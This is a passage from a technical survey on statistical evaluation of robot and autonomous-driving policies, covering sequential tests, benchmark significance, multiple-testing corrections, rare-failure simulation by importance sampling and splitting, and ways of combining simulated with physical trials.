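The rule works like a series of bets that the new policy will score higher. The algorithm uses earlier results to choose the stake, a fraction $\xi_n$ between 0 and 1, before seeing the next pair. If the new policy is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and a gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. The test therefore stops and declares an improvement when $X$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 at the 5 percent level. If the stake is 0.5 and the new policy scores 0.75 against 0.25 in every pair, each pair multiplies $X$ by 1.25, and the test stops after 14 pairs.

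Snyder and colleagues replayed data from five physical tasks in a Toyota study with 50 trials per policy and task, or 500 in all. STEP would have needed 376 trials when each was scored as a success or failure, and N-SCORE would have needed 286 with partial credit for completed steps. For simulated tasks, the total was 2,000 trials, of which STEP would have needed 1,280 and N-SCORE 598. In an apple-slicing task, no method reached a decision from successes and failures, but partial credit settled the comparison after 29 trials per policy.

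Most of this gain comes from the finer score. An older betting method that used the same partial credit needed 260 trials on the physical tasks, fewer than N-SCORE. N-SCORE did better on data from RoboArena, a shared programme of physical robot tests. It separated all four policies in 1,419 trials, while the older method used 1,881 and could not separate two of them.

Partial credit also changes what the comparison measures. In a pancake task that Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe, one policy flipped the pancake in all 23 trials but served it successfully in only four. Another flipped it in 16 of 17 trials and served it successfully in 11. A score that gave most of its credit for flipping could rank the first policy higher, even though it served the pancake far less often. The team therefore has to choose the weights before the test, like any other criterion.

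### Toyota's study of large behaviour models

A large behaviour model is a policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks, which developers can then fine-tune on one. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at Toyota Research Institute tested whether this broad training helps. The team trained models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and ran 1,800 physical trials to compare them with policies trained from scratch on a single task.

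For each starting scene, the evaluator ran every policy once, in random order and without knowing which was which. Between runs, the evaluator reset the scene by matching it to an overlaid image. The evaluator also answered yes-or-no questions about each step. Other people rechecked about 27 percent of the nearly 2,700 trials and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3 percent of them.

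The fine-tuned model did better when the team pooled the tasks. Results for separate tasks were more mixed.

| Setting | Tasks | Tasks where the fine-tuned model was significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, familiar tasks | 3 | 2 |
| Physical, familiar tasks, changed conditions | 5 | 2 |
| Simulated, familiar tasks | 16 | 3 |
| Simulated, familiar tasks, changed conditions | 16 | 10 |
| Physical, new tasks, by success | 5 | 2 |
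| Physical, new tasks, by steps completed | 5 | 4 |

The team did not correct for the number of tasks, so among 16 tasks with no real difference it could expect up to 0.8 false alarms on average. Significant differences on ten of the 16 tasks are therefore convincing evidence, while differences on only three are much weaker evidence. In one simulated task the fine-tuned model was significantly worse, largely because the robot never moved from its starting pose in 89 of 200 trials. Each policy came from a single training run, so the team cannot tell from these results how much the advantage would vary if it trained the models again.

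The team aimed for tasks with success rates near 50 percent, where differences are easiest to see. This makes the comparison efficient, but it also makes the success rates a poor guide to how often such a robot would fail in a kitchen.

### The LIBERO audit

Most comparisons between robot policies rely on published benchmark scores. LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, appeared in 79 papers in March 2026. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reported improvements over the previous best score were larger than chance would explain.

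Papers usually give only the overall success rate, which is not enough for a matched test. Suppose the old policy succeeds in 485 of 500 trials (97 percent) and the new one in 490 (98 percent). If the new policy fixed five of the 15 old failures and caused no new ones, the one-sided p-value is 0.03. If it fixed all 15 and caused ten new ones, the p-value is 0.21.

Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated which improvements would be significant no matter how the two systems' outcomes matched up trial by trial. Only 19.8 percent of the claims on LIBERO met this standard, and 19.7 percent on SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark. The shares were higher on RoboCasa (53.3 percent) and RoboTwin 2.0 (73.7 percent), partly because fewer papers report on these benchmarks and their scores lie further apart. Many of the remaining claims could still prove significant if papers released the outcome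 of every trial, which Jiang and colleagues ask benchmarks to require.

A significant gain on LIBERO may still not mean much. A small model that could not read the instructions and received only a number for each task scored within one percentage point of the best published result on three of the four groups of tasks.

### Several systems and tasks at once

Comparing five policies pairwise takes ten tests, and comparing fourteen, as *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) does, takes 91. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level $\alpha$ by the number of tests, so if $\alpha$ is 5 percent, each of ten tests needs a p-value of at most 0.5 percent. Holm's method, which *LIBERO-MAX* uses, gives the same protection against false positives with more power. For ten tests, it compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/10$, the next with $\alpha/9$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

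Suppose the four smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.012, and the others exceed 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.05$, two differences are significant under the Bonferroni correction and three under Holm's. Both corrections keep the chance of even one false claim below 5 percent. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/10$, and accepts the differences with the $k$ smallest p-values. Here it accepts four. It limits only the expected share of false claims among those accepted, and this weaker guarantee suits a search for promising changes better than a decision to release a robot.

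*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Benjamini–Hochberg whose guarantee holds under any dependence between tests, which the usual guarantee does not. This version replaces p-values with e-values, which measure evidence and average at most 1 when there is no effect, like the winnings in N-SCORE. With ten tests at the 5 percent level, making one claim requires an e-value of at least 200, while making four requires at least 50 for each. In searches for behaviour patterns in generative models, the method reduced the share of claims that were false from between 40 and 95 percent to about 10 percent, the limit the researchers had set. The searches also made 36 percent fewer true discoveries on average.

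When a team compares two policies on several tasks, whether it must correct for multiple tests depends on its claim. Claiming that one policy is better on at least one of three tasks requires correcting for three chances of a false alarm, but claiming that it is better on all three does not, because every test must succeed. Snyder and colleagues tested the second claim with STEP at a 1 percent false-alarm rate per task and reported an overall rate of 3 percent. Their result holds at 1 percent, and they could have stopped sooner by using 3 percent for each task.

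Results that are not significant on individual tasks can together support a claim about average performance across tasks. If a new policy succeeds in 14 of 20 trials and the other policy in 10 of 20 on each of five tasks, no single result is significant. But the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the policies within each task and then adds up the differences, gives a p-value below 0.01. *SHAPE* (2026) uses this test with 20 trials per task.

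### Showing that an update is no worse

An update is often meant to make a system faster or cheaper, and the developer only needs to know that it has not made performance worse. A result of "no significant difference" does not establish this. If the old version succeeds in 45 of 50 trials and the update in 43, the p-value is 0.76, yet the data are compatible with the update's success rate being 15 percentage points lower.

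In a non-inferiority test, the team has to show that the update is not unacceptably worse than the old system. It first sets a margin $m$, the largest loss it would accept, and assumes that the update is worse by at least that much. It accepts the update only if the lower confidence bound on the difference in success rates (new minus old) is above $-m$. A small or careless test therefore makes the update less likely to be accepted, rather than more likely.

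If both versions really succeed with probability $p$, the number of trials needed for each, with a one-sided 5 percent level and 80 percent power, is about

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 2p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

For a success rate of 90 percent, a margin of 5 points requires 445 trials per version, and a 10-point margin requires 111. Running both versions from the same starting positions can greatly reduce the number of trials, because an updated policy often behaves like its predecessor. The share of starts on which the versions disagree then replaces the factor $2p(1-p)$. If that share is 8 percent instead of 18, about 198 matched pairs are enough for the 5-point margin.

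An equivalence test, which must also rule out a large improvement, needs the same care. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) reports some findings of no detectable difference and some of equivalence, without correcting for the number of comparisons. A correction would widen every confidence interval. The paper notes that its findings of no detectable difference would still hold, but its findings of equivalence might not, because they require narrow intervals.

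The team has to set the margin based on the harm an extra failure would cause, and compare each update with a fixed reference version. If it compares each update only with the previous one, four updates that each lose just under 5 percentage points could lower a policy's success rate from 90 percent to nearly 70 while passing every test.

Repeatedly testing updates on one benchmark can also lead developers to accept changes that are not real improvements. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) simulates developers who keep any change that raises the score on the same 2,000 test cases. In one run, three of the 14 changes they kept were not real improvements. A Bonferroni-style rule avoided such mistakes in that run by accepting no changes. Over 30 runs, its average gain was 2.4 percentage points instead of 7.0.

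Showing non-inferiority takes many trials when failures are rare. If a drone fails once in 1,000 landings, showing that an update has not doubled that rate takes roughly 12,000 landings with each version.

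## Estimating rare failures by simulation

Few teams can fly 12,000 landings to check each drone update, but a simulator can run them overnight. Even a simulator is slow at estimating failure rates near one in a million if it draws its trials directly from the operational profile. Faster methods run dangerous cases more often than they occur in use, then correct the estimate for this oversampling.

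### The cost of plain simulation

Plain Monte Carlo simulation draws $n$ situations at random from the profile, runs each one and reports the share that fail. If the failure rate is $\theta$, the relative standard error of the result, meaning the standard error divided by $\theta$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\theta}{n\theta}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\theta}}.$$

Since $n\theta$ is the expected number of failures, a relative standard error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures. At a failure rate of one in a million, that takes 100 million runs. If each run takes a second, one computer needs just over three years and a thousand computers need 28 hours. The developer would have to repeat the runs after every retraining, and nearly all of them would simulate landings without a failure.

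### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws situations from a more dangerous distribution $q(x)$ in place of the profile $p(x)$. With $I(x)=1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise, multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the failure rate unchanged:

$$\theta=\int I(x)\,p(x)\,dx=\int I(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx .$$

The second integral is an average over situations drawn from $q$, so the tester can estimate it from $n$ runs:

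$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}I(x_i)\,w(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} .$$

If $q$ makes a situation a thousand times more common than it is in use, that situation gets a weight of one thousandth. The same kind of ratio corrected the test set with too many cats, but here the tester distorts the sample on purpose. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated tests, as long as $q$ gives some probability to every situation in which the system can fail.

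Suppose that a tenth of the runs under $q$ fail, and that all the failures have the same weight. If the true failure rate is one in a million, that weight must be $10^{-5}$. The estimate is then uncertain only because the share of runs that fail varies by chance. With $n$ runs, that share has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{0.9/(0.1n)}$. Getting this down to 10 percent takes 900 runs, compared with about 100 million in ordinary simulation.

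In practice the weights are unequal, so the test needs more runs. Suppose sideways gusts follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, with positive values for gusts from the left. A drone fails whenever a gust from the left exceeds 9.5 metres per second, which happens about once in a million landings. If the tester moves the centre of the distribution to 9.5, half of the runs fail. A failure at 9.5 has a weight of $1.3\times10^{-5}$, while one at 11.5 has a weight of $1.1\times10^{-7}$. The test then needs about 540 runs for a 10 percent error, compared with 100 if the weights were equal.

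### Finding a dangerous distribution

The best possible $q$ produces only failures, in the same relative proportions as in use. Every run would then have weight $\theta$, and a single run would give the exact answer. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing $\theta$, so testers look for an approximation.

The cross-entropy method does this in rounds. The tester chooses a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with any centre, and starts from the profile. In each round, the simulator runs a batch of situations, and the algorithm keeps those with the worst safety margins, for example the worst tenth. It then fits a new distribution to them, weighting each by $p/q$ so that likely dangers count for more than unlikely ones. The rounds continue until all the situations it keeps are failures. For the gusts, with large batches, the centre moves from 0 to 3.5, 6.6, 9.6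 and then 9.9 metres per second. The tester then estimates the failure rate from fresh runs.

The cross-entropy method is named after the measure of mismatch between two distributions that its fitting step minimises. If a drone fails in strong gusts from either side, a single bell-shaped curve cannot fit both groups of failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes the estimates as less stable when there are several failure regions.

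When each run takes a lot of computation, a tester can fit a faster statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose $q$. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) combined such a model with importance sampling to estimate failure probabilities for certification. Errors in the statistical model make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, provided that the estimate is calculated only from runs of the real software.

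### Splitting

Splitting reaches rare failures in stages and needs no weights. The idea dates from work by Kahn and Harris in 1951, as Corso and colleagues note in their survey. Let $c(x)$ be the safety margin of a run, with failure below $\epsilon_K$. The tester sets a series of falling thresholds, and the failure probability is the product of the chances of getting from each to the next:

$$\theta=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P\big(c(x)<\epsilon_k\mid c(x)<\epsilon_{k-1}\big),\qquad \epsilon_0=\infty .$$

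For the drone, the first threshold might be the margin that separates the worst tenth of landings from the rest. The algorithm discards the rest, copies the worst tenth and slightly changes the conditions of each copy. It accepts a change only if the landing's margin stays below the threshold. A further acceptance rule keeps the relative frequencies of conditions among the copies the same as in the profile. The worst tenth of this new batch sets the second threshold.

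A one-in-a-million failure takes six stages, each with a probability of one tenth. If the runs in each stage were independent, the relative standard error with $N$ runs per stage would be $\sqrt{6\times9/N}$, so a relative standard error of 10 percent would take 5,400 runs per stage, or about 32,000 in all. In practice it takes more, because copies resemble their parents and so the runs are not independent.

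The method relies on near misses to guide it towards failures. It can learn from a drone that drifts further off centre as the wind rises, but not from one that lands perfectly until its detector mistakes a painted roof for the pad. It also needs a measure of how close each run comes to failure. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) calculates this margin from formal traffic rules during a simulated lane change.

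### The 2018 highway study

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to entire learned driving systems. The simulator reproduced 2 kilometres of Interstate 80 in California, where the car under test drove among five others. One of the systems tested used mainly lidar, and the other also used camera images. To model the other cars, the researchers trained several neural networks to imitate drivers in recorded traffic and treated the differences between the networks as differences between human drivers. The search could change the cars' starting positions, headings and speeds, as well as 404 parameters of their driving.

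A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision, the time left before impact at current speeds, fell below a threshold. These are the results for the lidar driver at the lowest threshold.

| Method | Runs in the estimate | Dangerous runs per million | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Plain | 100,000 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

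O'Kelly and colleagues reported that their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain simulation. For the lidar driver, however, their table leaves out the 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) used to search for the distribution. If all 600,000 runs had gone to plain simulation, the standard error would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. The evidence for the method is stronger for the camera driver, where the search took only 20,000 runs.

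The cross-entropy estimate was below the estimate from the largest plain sample in seven of eight comparisons across both drivers and all thresholds, twice by about 2.5 combined standard errors. The comparisons overlap, because a run below one threshold is also below the higher ones. Still, we would expect low estimates from a sampler that rarely generates some kinds of dangerous run.

A follow-up, *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system for ordinary cars, in ten-second highway runs with varying weather. Corso and colleagues cite the paper as an application of splitting to systems with many parameters.

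### Learned adversarial traffic

Longer drives create a problem for importance sampling. The weight of a drive is the product of one ratio for every choice that another driver makes:

$$w=\prod_{k}\frac{p(u_k\mid s_k)}{q(u_k\mid s_k)},$$

where $s_k$ is the traffic situation at step $k$ and $u_k$ the manoeuvre. The variance of the estimate depends on the average squared weight. If altering one manoeuvre raises that average by 5 percent, altering 381 of them multiplies it by more than 100 million.

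Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, got around this by altering very few. The cars near the vehicle under test made about 381 manoeuvres per mile, and the program changed 6.5 of them. At each second it calculated a criticality for every possible manoeuvre of every nearby car:

$$\text{criticality}=P(\text{manoeuvre in normal traffic})\times P(\text{crash}\mid\text{manoeuvre}).$$

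The first factor came from recorded driving in Michigan. The second came from a stand-in for the tested vehicle, built from standard car-following and lane-changing models, because testers usually do not know how the real vehicle will react. Only the car with the highest criticality departed from normal behaviour. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ it chose among manoeuvres in proportion to their criticality, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it drove normally, which limits the effect of errors in the stand-in.

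In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to set how often the dangerous manoeuvres occurred, rewarding it for lowering the variance of the crash estimate. Ordinary training failed because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so they trained only on moments when a crash was possible and discarded over 99 percent of the time steps.

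Both studies counted the tests needed for a 90 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 30 percent.

| Year and setting | Plain tests | Adversarial tests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, highway, rule-based driver | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| 2021, highway, learned driver | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| 2023, two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 2023, three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
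| 2023, roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| 2023, real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The simulated results are good evidence that the correction works. In 2023 Feng and colleagues ran 234 million ordinary tests and 3.15 million adversarial ones, and the weighted crash rates from the adversarial tests matched the ordinary rates for each type of crash. The ratios of ordinary to adversarial tests don't include the effort of training the traffic. The method could also be more efficient. In the adversarial tests of the 2021 learned driver, 4.6 percent ended in a crash, and with equal weights about 620 tests would have given the same precision as the 23,200.

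The claim that the method is 100,000 times faster comes from the last row. A real car drove on an empty track at Mcity, a test facility at the University of Michigan, while a computer fed virtual traffic into its sensors. The figure of 21 million plain tests was calculated, and nobody drove them. Even with equal weights, reaching the stated precision requires about two dozen virtual crashes in the 117 runs. A sample of that size can easily miss a type of crash.

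### A whole driving system in city traffic

The same Michigan group later tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on a simulated copy of the Mcity streets. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours of computing. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

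The runs also exposed faults that the team had not thought to test for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position relative to the simulated car, the software tried to plan a new path and froze. The developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.

The main advance over the earlier studies is the traffic model, which *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. Recorded driving contains too few crashes to show how people cause them, so the model gives every simulated driver a small probability of overlooking a neighbouring car for a while. An optimiser adjusts the probabilities of different human errors, by at most a factor of two per round, until the mix of simulated crash types matches police records.

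The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.93 simulated crashes per million miles for human drivers, compared with 3.00 in the records, and presents this as confirmation that the model is realistic. The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team had tuned the model to crash records. The comparison also covers crashes between human drivers, who may react differently to an autonomous vehicle that stops for no visible reason.

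The study also needed importance sampling less than its predecessors did. At 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, plain simulation would reach a 10 percent error in about 33,000 miles. The result shows that the approach can handle a whole driving system in city traffic, but it does not show that the approach can measure the crash rate of a system as safe as a human driver.

The 21 million plain tests calculated in the 2023 track test imply about 1.4 crashes per million runs for a car with an earlier version of Autoware at the same facility. The later figure is 3,010 crashes per million miles. The two rates need not agree, because the software, routes and traffic models differed and a run was not defined as one mile. But the gap is far larger than either error bar, so anyone who quotes such a rate should also state which software and traffic model produced it.

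### Recent sampling methods

Much of the other work since 2025 replaces the simple distributions of the cross-entropy method with generative neural networks, which can represent several separate groups of failures. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines several such networks to cover different failure regions. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares the cross-entropy method with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. In one traffic scenario, the cross-entropy method generated no failures at all. In another, it scored 0.24 for coverage, which measures how much of the range of true failures the samples reach. The diffusion model scored 0.43 but still missed much of the range.

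These methods now work on industrial software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports failures of a commercial self-driving truck system that plain simulation did not find. The study aimed to find and diagnose failures, which does not by itself give a failure rate. Evidence on accuracy comes mostly from numerical examples with known answers. For instance, *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates for probabilities down to $10^{-5}$, which is still 10,000 times aviation's limit of one in a billion.

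### Small error bars on wrong answers

A few huge weights can dominate an estimate. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs fail, 99 of them with a weight of 0.00001 and one with a weight of 0.01. The estimated rate is 1.1 per million. Without the one heavy run it would be 0.1 per million. Testers can detect this with the effective number of failures,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2},$$

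where the sums cover the failed runs. Here it is 1.2, so the 100 failures are worth about as much as one. A tester should report this number, and the share of the total that comes from the largest weight, along with every estimate.

A tester cannot use the effective number to detect a type of failure that never appeared in the runs. Suppose the drone also fails in gusts from the right above 8 metres per second, which occur 32 times in a million landings. The tester who centred the distribution on gusts of 9.5 metres per second from the left would meet such a gust about once in $10^{18}$ runs. After 540 runs, the estimate would be close to 1 per million with an estimated error of 10 percent, while the true rate would be 33 per million. The method is still unbiased because a run with such a gust would have a weight of over 10 trillion, but no tester will do enough runs to see one.

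*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves that in such a two-sided example, the estimate can settle far below the true value while the measured error looks small. Feng and colleagues met a similar problem in 2023. When they trained the traffic network on data from its own current behaviour, crashes became more frequent during training, but the resulting environment underestimated the crash rate. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy.

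Missing a failure region matters only if that region contributes much to the failure rate. If the drone failed in gusts from the right only above 12 metres per second, that would add a thousandth to the total, but a stray run in that region would have an enormous weight and spoil the estimate. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) therefore argues that judging a sampler by its variance alone can be too strict. It is hard, though, for a tester to know that the missing region is minor.

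A tester can check that the weights of all the runs, including the successes, average about 1. In the gust example the average would typically be well under 0.1, a sign that the runs have covered only a small part of the conditions in the profile. The tester can also restart the search from different places, or run a separate falsification search and check whether $q$ would ever have produced the failures found that way. Finally, the tester can estimate the probability of a less rare event, such as landing more than 2 metres off centre, by both importance sampling and plain simulation. If the two estimates disagree, there is reason to distrust the estimate for the rarer failure, although agreement does not prove it right.

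Splitting can also miss regions. In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) explain that the copied runs can become trapped in one part of the space of conditions. They choose the intermediate stages so that surviving runs remain in several directions.

### Guaranteed bounds

Some methods give bounds that hold for any number of runs. If no failed run can have a weight above $M$, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 percent upper bound:

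$$\theta\le\hat\theta+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}} .$$

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) builds on inequalities of this kind. In the original gust example, $M$ is $1.3\times10^{-5}$, and an estimate of 1.0 per million from 900 runs gives a bound of about 1.5 per million. But that value of $M$ is based on the assumption that the drone never fails in a gust below 9.5 from the left or in any gust from the right, which is part of what the test was meant to check.

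A tester can avoid the assumption by drawing a tenth of the runs from the profile itself, so that no weight can exceed 10. But with $M=10$, the upper bound on the failure probability after 10,000 runs without a failure is 12 percent, compared with 0.03 percent if all 10,000 were drawn from the profile. The 1,000 runs that are drawn from the profile also have only a 3 percent chance of including one of the missing gusts from the right.

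*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) places part of $q$ around the most likely failure in each part of the failure region. Its guarantee requires that any condition more extreme than a failing one also fails. This is plausible for a drone pushed off course by wind, but much less so for an image detector, which may miss the pad in moderate glare and detect it in strong glare.

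*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for splitting that still holds if the tester stops early. It measures closeness to failure by an input's position in a neural network's internal representation, rather than by a margin written by an engineer. On misclassified handwritten digits, where plain simulation could supply the true rate, its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of conventional splitting.

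The guarantee uses the same mathematics as the betting test for robot policies. If no stage overestimates its probability on average, the running estimate has at most a 5 percent chance of ever exceeding 20 times the true value. This limits overestimates, but a safety claim needs protection against underestimates, and copies trapped in one region can produce them without breaking the assumption. Importance sampling has the same asymmetry. Its estimate is unbiased and cannot be negative, so it will rarely be far too high, but it can be too low nearly every time.

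### When the traffic model is wrong

Every weight contains $p(x)$, so an error in the assumed profile causes an error in the estimated failure rate. If the standard deviation of the gusts is 2.2 metres per second rather than the assumed 2, the drone fails 7.9 times in a million landings instead of once. Estimates of rare failures are especially sensitive to such errors because they depend on the extremes of the profile, where there are the fewest records.

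Traffic models contain many assumptions of this kind. In the 2021 study by Feng and colleagues, drivers chose their manoeuvres independently at each step, so two drivers could not react to each other's signals in the same second. The 2023 study varied only the road layout and the other vehicles, so its rates exclude failures caused by rain or low sun. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their estimates are most useful when the traffic model is accurate, but point out that the search can still find dangerous situations with an inaccurate model.

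The stand-in for the tested vehicle is a less serious source of error because the weights correct for it, but it can still hide failures. Liu and colleagues base their stand-in on human drivers, so a manoeuvre that a person would handle easily gets a criticality near zero, even if the tested software handles it badly. The simulator then produces that manoeuvre only as often as real traffic does, so a few thousand laps may not include it.

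Testers can estimate the failure rate under an alternative profile $p'$ by reusing the same runs with the weights $p'(x)/q(x)$, without running more simulations. For example, the tester could use the 540 runs centred on gusts of 9.5 to estimate the rate for a standard deviation of 2.2 as well, and report both rates. The results apply to the simulated drone, and only physical trials can show whether the real one fails in the same gusts.

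## Combining simulated and physical trials

A team testing outdoors might manage 100 drone landings in a month, too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. If the team also simulates the same 100 landings, it can measure the simulator's error and use it to correct the failure rate estimated from a much larger set of simulated landings.

### Running the same trial twice

A matched pair is one physical trial and one simulated trial under the same conditions. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built such pairs for a small robot arm that moves household objects. Hickok laid out 45 scenes in a simulator, then projected the outlines of the simulated objects into the overhead camera's view to reproduce each scene on a real table. Five policies attempted every scene in both settings.

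| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent that calls Galaxea 0.5 to grasp | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The simulator ranked the policies correctly but overestimated each one's success by 9 to 31 percentage points. Of the 225 pairs, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the robot. This was partly because the real plastic bin weighed far less than its simulated copy, so the real arm knocked it out of place.

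Other robot studies also found that simulators ranked policies well but estimated their success rates poorly. The simulator in *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, although its success rates were off by an average of 31 percentage points. In *SimFoundry* (2026), a policy that stacked dishes in every physical trial succeeded in 34 percent of simulated trials, yet the simulator ranked no policies in the wrong order on that task. Such a simulator can help a team choose between policies, but the team cannot take a failure rate from its raw results. Even the ranking may not hold in a new set-up. Hickok cites a retest of SIMPLER, a widely used simulator, in which the simulated rankings agreed only weakly with those from 1,115 new physical trials.

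Matching average success rates do not show that the same trials fail. Suppose the drone team gets these results from 100 matched landings.

| | Simulated failure | Simulated success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Real success | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The correlation between the two outcomes is 0.70. If only three landings had failed in both settings, the number expected by chance, the totals could still be 20 and 15, but the correlation would be zero. The simulator would then give no information about which landings fail.

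Published correlations often measure how well policies' average scores in simulation agree with their average scores in real trials. In Hickok's study, that correlation was 0.90. Once differences between the policies' averages are removed, the study's counts imply a correlation of only about 0.38 between simulated and real outcomes on the same scene. A team that wants to correct one policy's failure rate needs the same-scene correlation.

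### Correcting the simulated average

Let $Y$ be 1 if a landing fails outdoors and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be the simulated outcome under the same conditions. The real failure rate is the simulated rate plus the average difference:

$$\theta=E[f]+E[Y-f].$$

The team estimates the first term from $N$ extra simulated landings and the second from $n$ matched pairs:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

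Suppose 13 percent of 100,000 extra simulated landings fail. In the matched pairs, the drone failed 5 percentage points more often outdoors than in simulation, so the corrected estimate of the outdoor failure rate is 18 percent. This is below the 20 percent observed outdoors because the 100 matched landings happened to be slightly harder than average. The simulated drone failed 15 percent of them, compared with 13 percent overall.

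Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. They developed it to combine a few reliable labels with many predictions from a machine-learning model. An older technique, control variates, gives the simulator an adjustable weight $\beta$:

$$\hat\theta_\beta=\bar Y_{\text{pairs}}-\beta\left(\bar f_{\text{pairs}}-\bar f_{\text{extra}}\right).$$

A weight of 1 gives the previous formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. Any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate if the pairs and the extra simulations are random samples from the same operational profile, because the two simulated averages then have the same expected value.

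Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best weight from the variance of the estimate:

$$V(\beta)=\frac{\sigma_Y^2-2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)+\beta^2\sigma_f^2}{n}+\frac{\beta^2\sigma_f^2}{N}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\beta^*=\frac{N}{N+n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{\sigma_f^2},\qquad V(\beta^*)=\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

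where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. For the drone, the best weight is 0.78 and the estimate becomes 18.4 percent. Its standard error is 2.9 percentage points, compared with 4.0 from the physical landings alone. The variance has fallen by about half, so the 100 matched landings are worth nearly 200 physical ones.

| Correlation | Physical trials that 100 matched pairs are worth, with ample simulation |
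|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

Extra simulation soon adds little. At a correlation of 0.7, the first 1,000 extra runs make the 100 pairs as informative as 180 physical trials, and no number of further runs can raise that above 196. To improve on that, the team needs more pairs or a better simulator.

### Savings on robots and cars

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They made 3D models of about 120 objects, each from a single photograph, and scored each trial from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp. Each analysis used 60 matched pairs of physical and simulated results. To reduce chance differences within a pair, they used the same random seed in both settings and averaged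 20 simulations, moving the object slightly each time.

| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
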